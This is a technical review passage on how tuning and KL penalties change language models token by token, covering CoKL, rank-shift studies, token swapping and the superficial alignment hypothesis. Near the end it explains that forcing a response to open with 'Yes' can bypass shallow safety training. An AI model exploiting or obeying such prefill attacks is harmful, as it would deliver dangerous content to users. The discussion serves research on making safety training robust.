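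Reinforcement learning shifted the four models by only 1.5 points on average. It used a β of 0.005, a hundredth of the largest SFT penalty, so a strong penalty can't explain the small shift. Elcock and colleagues also used a lower learning rate for reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the difference.

### A penalty on correct answers only

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper from August 2026, argues that a penalty on the whole policy blocks learning unnecessarily. The argument starts by splitting the KL in the same way as the minimum-KL formula, with correctness as the behaviour. In the reverse direction, the split is

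$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{change in accuracy}} + \; p\,K_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,K_{\text{wrong}}$$

where *p* and *q* are the shares of correct answers from the reference model and the policy. K_correct measures how much the mix of correct answers has changed, and K_wrong does the same for wrong answers. An ordinary penalty therefore discourages the policy from becoming more accurate and also holds it to the reference model's particular mistakes. Neither helps to preserve good solutions. The researchers propose penalising K_correct alone and call the method correctness-conditioned KL, or CoKL.

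With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they derive the accuracy of the ideal policy under each penalty. For the usual direction, the log odds of a correct answer rise by 1/β. For the reverse direction, the accuracy is

$$q = \frac{1 - \beta + \sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + 4\beta p}}{2}$$

| Accuracy of reference model | β | Ideal accuracy, usual KL | Ideal accuracy, reverse direction | Ideal accuracy, CoKL |
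|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 99.99% | 93% | 100% |
| 30% | 1 | 54% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 100% |

The ordinary KL penalty always keeps the ideal policy below perfect accuracy, but the shortfall is serious mainly when β is large. At a β of 0.1, it is negligible for a reference model that already succeeds 30% of the time. CoKL would not penalize a policy that became half as accurate on an old task but kept the same mix of correct answers. Adding a term meant to prevent such a loss did not consistently improve retention.

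Their main experiment is unusual because the new task had no checkable answers. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, where a reward model scored the responses. During the chat stage, they applied CoKL to mathematics prompts that the reference model had solved at least once. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means the model kept everything it had gained, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty. For chat, 100 is the score of the model trained without a penalty, and 0 is the score before the chat stage.

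| Penalty | 0.6B: maths, chat | 1.7B: maths, chat | 4B: maths, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| Usual KL | 68, 85 | 26, 102 | −340, 78 |
| KL in the reverse direction | 71, 93 | 73, 98 | 45, 102 |
| CoKL | 72, 101 | 75, 101 | 46, 104 |

CoKL best balanced learning chat with retaining mathematics at every model size. With it, the two larger models kept a good part of their mathematical ability and learned chat as well as they did without a penalty. But most of its advantage over the usual penalty came from the direction of the KL. Restricting the reverse-direction penalty to correct answers added at most 2 points in mathematics and between 2 and 8 in chat. The largest model lost more than four times as much mathematical ability with the usual penalty as with no penalty, so adding a KL penalty does not guarantee less forgetting.

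Applying CoKL to preferences would require a definition of a correct response. The researchers suggest counting a response as correct if its reward-model score exceeds a threshold, but if the reward model scores responses wrongly, CoKL could protect the wrong ones. The chat results are also reward-model scores, so over-optimisation may have inflated them.

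## Comparisons of models token by token before and after tuning

When researchers compare a tuned model with the original at every token of a response, they usually find large changes at a few tokens and almost none at the rest. If those few tokens determine the answer, it can change completely even though the average KL per token is low.

### One token that decides the answer

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. The reference model begins with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, then explains its answer. Tuning raises "No" to 90% without changing how the model continues after either word. This change requires a KL divergence of 1.76 nats, according to the minimum-KL formula.

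Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" or "No" and then explains its answer, and tuning raises the probability of "No" from 10% to 90% without changing how the model continues after either word. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 1.76 nats, all of it from the first token. Averaged over a 200-token response, that is less than 0.01 nats per token. If everyone prefers "No", and two answers with the same first word count as a tie, worth half a win each, the tuned model wins 90% of comparisons with the reference model.

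Unlike the first policy, which reversed its answer at a single word, another policy could have the same average KL per token because its probabilities changed slightly at every token. At 0.0088 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any token's probability to about 7 percentage points.

### How the original model ranks the tuned model's tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for concentrated changes in real models. They gave a tuned model a prompt and generated a response by always taking the most likely next token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same prompt and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

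Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts and found that, on average, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. They found similarly few shifted positions when comparing Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. On their project page, they put the share of affected tokens at about 5% to 8%.

Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety. They included greetings ("Hello", "Thank"), words that introduce a list ("Here"), transitions ("However"), refusals and apologies ("cannot", "sorry"), and the "Remember" that begins a closing reminder. Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In one response, the pretrained model could supply the answer, "Chihuahua", and details of the dog's size once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

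Style and substance are hard to separate, though. A common word like "cannot" can determine whether the user gets any help, and people may care about that more than about any fact in the response.

Rank shifts also do not measure KL. In the bleach example, "No" was already the reference model's second choice, so the one position that changed the answer would count as marginal and the other 199 as unshifted. The two measures can disagree by much more:

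- Suppose the original model gives every token of a 200-token response a probability of 90%, and the tuned model gives each nearly 100%. Every position is unshifted, but the KL is about 21 nats.
- Suppose the original model gives four tokens probabilities of 21%, 20%, 20% and 19%. If tuning raises the last one to 22% and lowers all the others in proportion, the position counts as shifted, although its KL is only 0.003 nats.

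Lin and colleagues measured every shift from the pretrained model, so none of the three pairs isolates the effect of preference training. Llama-2-Chat had both SFT and RLHF, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only SFT. The SFT-only models had about as few shifted positions as the chat model, so the results provide little evidence about what RLHF added.

### Fewer shifts after reinforcement learning than after SFT

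Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, applied the same method separately to models trained with SFT and models trained with GRPO. They trained the models on programming problems that they had rewritten as reasoning questions in ordinary language.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

SFT shifted more than 20 times as many positions as GRPO, but it did not generally improve the models more. Qwen3-8B's average on general reasoning tests rose from 60.2 to 61.7 with SFT and to 63.8 with GRPO. For a distilled DeepSeek model, SFT did slightly better on the same tests. After SFT, many of the shifted words came from the wording of the training problems, such as "requested" and "allowed", while after GRPO more concerned the calculation, such as "count" and "sum".

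The KL penalty is unlikely to explain the small number of shifts, because its coefficient was only 0.001. But SFT used about 114,000 examples and GRPO about 10,000 prompts, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found the same contrast by comparing the probabilities themselves. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that never exceeds ln 2, between Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for one version, SimpleRL, and more than 83% for another, DAPO, which had no KL penalty. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

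Both studies rewarded correct answers, and preference tuning may spread its changes differently.

### Where in a response the KL falls

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of preference training by comparing a Llama-3 model tuned with DPO to the SFT checkpoint it started from. On 1,000 instructions, the per-token KL divergence between the two was high for the first tokens and much lower later in the response.

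They then tested whether DPO needs whole responses to learn from. They cut both responses in every preference pair to the same fraction of their length and used the pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are its win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.5% |
| Full responses | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 25.2% |
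| First 40% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 21.1% |

The first 40% of each response was enough for the full gain, while the first 25% gave none. All the gains are small, so the exact cut-off is uncertain. Reward models trained on human-written responses also lost little accuracy when the responses were cut in half, so the pattern is not just a result of using model-written text.

The differences are concentrated in early tokens partly because later tokens follow from earlier ones. Once a response has begun "I'm sorry, but", the pretrained model will usually complete the refusal without any tuning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that this predictability also limits what SFT and DPO can teach. A small increase in a token's score raises its probability *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p*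 is 99%. Later tokens of a refusal are already close to certain, so gradient updates mainly change the opening.

KL is not always concentrated in this way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a conversation before deciding how to respond. Its KL from a version without the safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. Its KL from the pretrained model was high from the first token and stayed high, because the pretrained model starts answering immediately. The choice of reference model therefore affects both where and how much tuning seems to have changed the model.

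The KL divergence also depends on the prompts. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, reports that KL from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and was very low on general ones.

### Swapping tokens between models

Researchers can test whether the changed tokens matter by putting one model's tokens into another model's response. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) did this with pretrained models in *NUDGING*. They first found that pretrained models tend to be uncertain where they disagree with their tuned versions. Positions where the pretrained model gave its top choice a probability below 50% made up 11% of the total but included over 80% of the positions that Lin and colleagues would call shifted.

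Their method lets a large pretrained model write until the probability of its top choice falls below a threshold of 30% or 40%. A much smaller tuned model then supplies one word, and the large model carries on. The small model supplies about 10% of the tokens. These are average scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge:

| Models (large, small) | Large pretrained model | Small tuned model | Large model with nudging | Large tuned model |
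|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging recovered 93% of the gain from tuning for Gemma-2 and slightly more than 100% for the other two models. It could beat the tuned models partly because tuning had introduced some systematic errors. When a question described several people flipping or not flipping a coin and asked how it ended up, the large tuned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models tended to answer that the chance was 50%, instead of tracking the flips.

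The scores measure correct answers, and the pretrained models scored low partly because they failed to follow instructions. On open-ended requests, which come closer to measuring human preference, GPT-4o rated the nudged models about as highly as the tuned ones.

Although nudging changes few tokens, its KL from the pretrained model is not small. With a 40% threshold, the pretrained model gives every inserted word a probability below 40%, so each insertion adds at least 0.92 nats. Twenty insertions in a 200-token response add at least 18 nats.

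*Sparse but Critical* ran the exchange in both directions. The team let one model write and took a token from the other wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the results were:

| Training | Tokens swapped | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Tuned model's tokens into the original's responses | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
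| SimpleRL | Original model's tokens into the tuned one's responses | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Tuned model's tokens into the original's responses | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Original model's tokens into the tuned one's responses | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing a small share of the original model's tokens with the tuned model's choices gave it the whole gain from tuning, and replacing a similar share of the tuned model's tokens with the original's choices removed that gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so the gain came from many token choices rather than one. At the changed positions, the tuned model's first choice was usually among the original model's top three. Most of the original model's replacements looked reasonable to a reader but made the solution go wrong.

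### Is alignment superficial?

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. The hypothesis comes from LIMA, a 2023 project that got good results from SFT on only 1,000 examples.

The URIAL method replaces tuning with a prompt that gives a pretrained model general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. On 1,000 varied requests, strong pretrained models with this prompt matched or beat the tuned models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. If a prompt can produce most of what people want, the pretrained model must already be capable of it.

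*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measured how much of the change is superficial, which it defines more narrowly as whatever a simple linear layer at the model's output can reproduce. Adding such a layer to the original model recovered, on average, 58% of tuning's gain on grade-school mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. It also removed almost all of the KL from the tuned model over roughly the first ten tokens, where the two models had differed most. The layer was less successful later in the response, so the smaller changes there seem to involve more than style.

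The hypothesis fits reasoning models less well. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted how often a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and smaller models disagreed about the most likely next token. Disagreement with a 1.5-billion-parameter pretrained or instruction-tuned model fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. Disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its pretrained version fell and remained low. Size does not explain this difference, since a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. Many of the tokens they disagreed on were words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of a sentence, which can change the direction of the reasoning even if they look stylistic.

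Comparing models token by token can also miss changes in the response as a whole. Lake, Choi and Durrett found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuned models tend to write longer responses, each covering information that the original model spreads over several responses. People may value having that information in one response, even if the original model would readily have written every part.

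Changes that are superficial in these senses can still satisfy people, because people often want a change of style, or a refusal where the model used to comply. But a preference that depends on a few opening tokens is easy to undo. In the bleach example, a user who can force the answer to begin with "Yes" will get the reference model's dangerous explanation every time, because tuning changed nothing after the first word. *ShallowDefend* notes that such attacks exploit the way safety training concentrates on a response's first tokens. Qi and colleagues warn that training on the start of responses may improve benchmark scores while leaving models further from human values.

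The KL on ordinary prompts would not reveal this weakness, and neither would the win rate, because judges normally see only responses that the model began itself. Developers can test for it by supplying the unwanted opening and checking whether the tuned model recovers. If the model's KL from the reference model is also close to zero after that opening, tuning has taught it little about how to recover.

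### What finished models cannot show

Comparing two finished models shows where they differ, but not which part of training caused the difference. Researchers need the checkpoint saved between SFT and preference training to separate the effects of those two stages. Separating the effect of the training method from that of the data requires new runs that start from the same checkpoint and change only the method or only the data.

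Agreement between the models also doesn't mean that the tuned model had nothing more to learn. Tuning may have left a token's probability unchanged because people were already content with it, because the preference data never covered it, or because the KL penalty coefficient β was too large. The probabilities look the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires further training.

Swapping tokens gives better evidence of cause, but researchers have so far used it mainly to study whether answers are correct. To study preferences the same way, they could take an SFT model and its preference-tuned version, replace tokens in the SFT model's responses with the tuned model's at the positions with the highest KL, and ask people to compare the results with both models' own responses. They would also need a control that swaps the same number of tokens at random positions.
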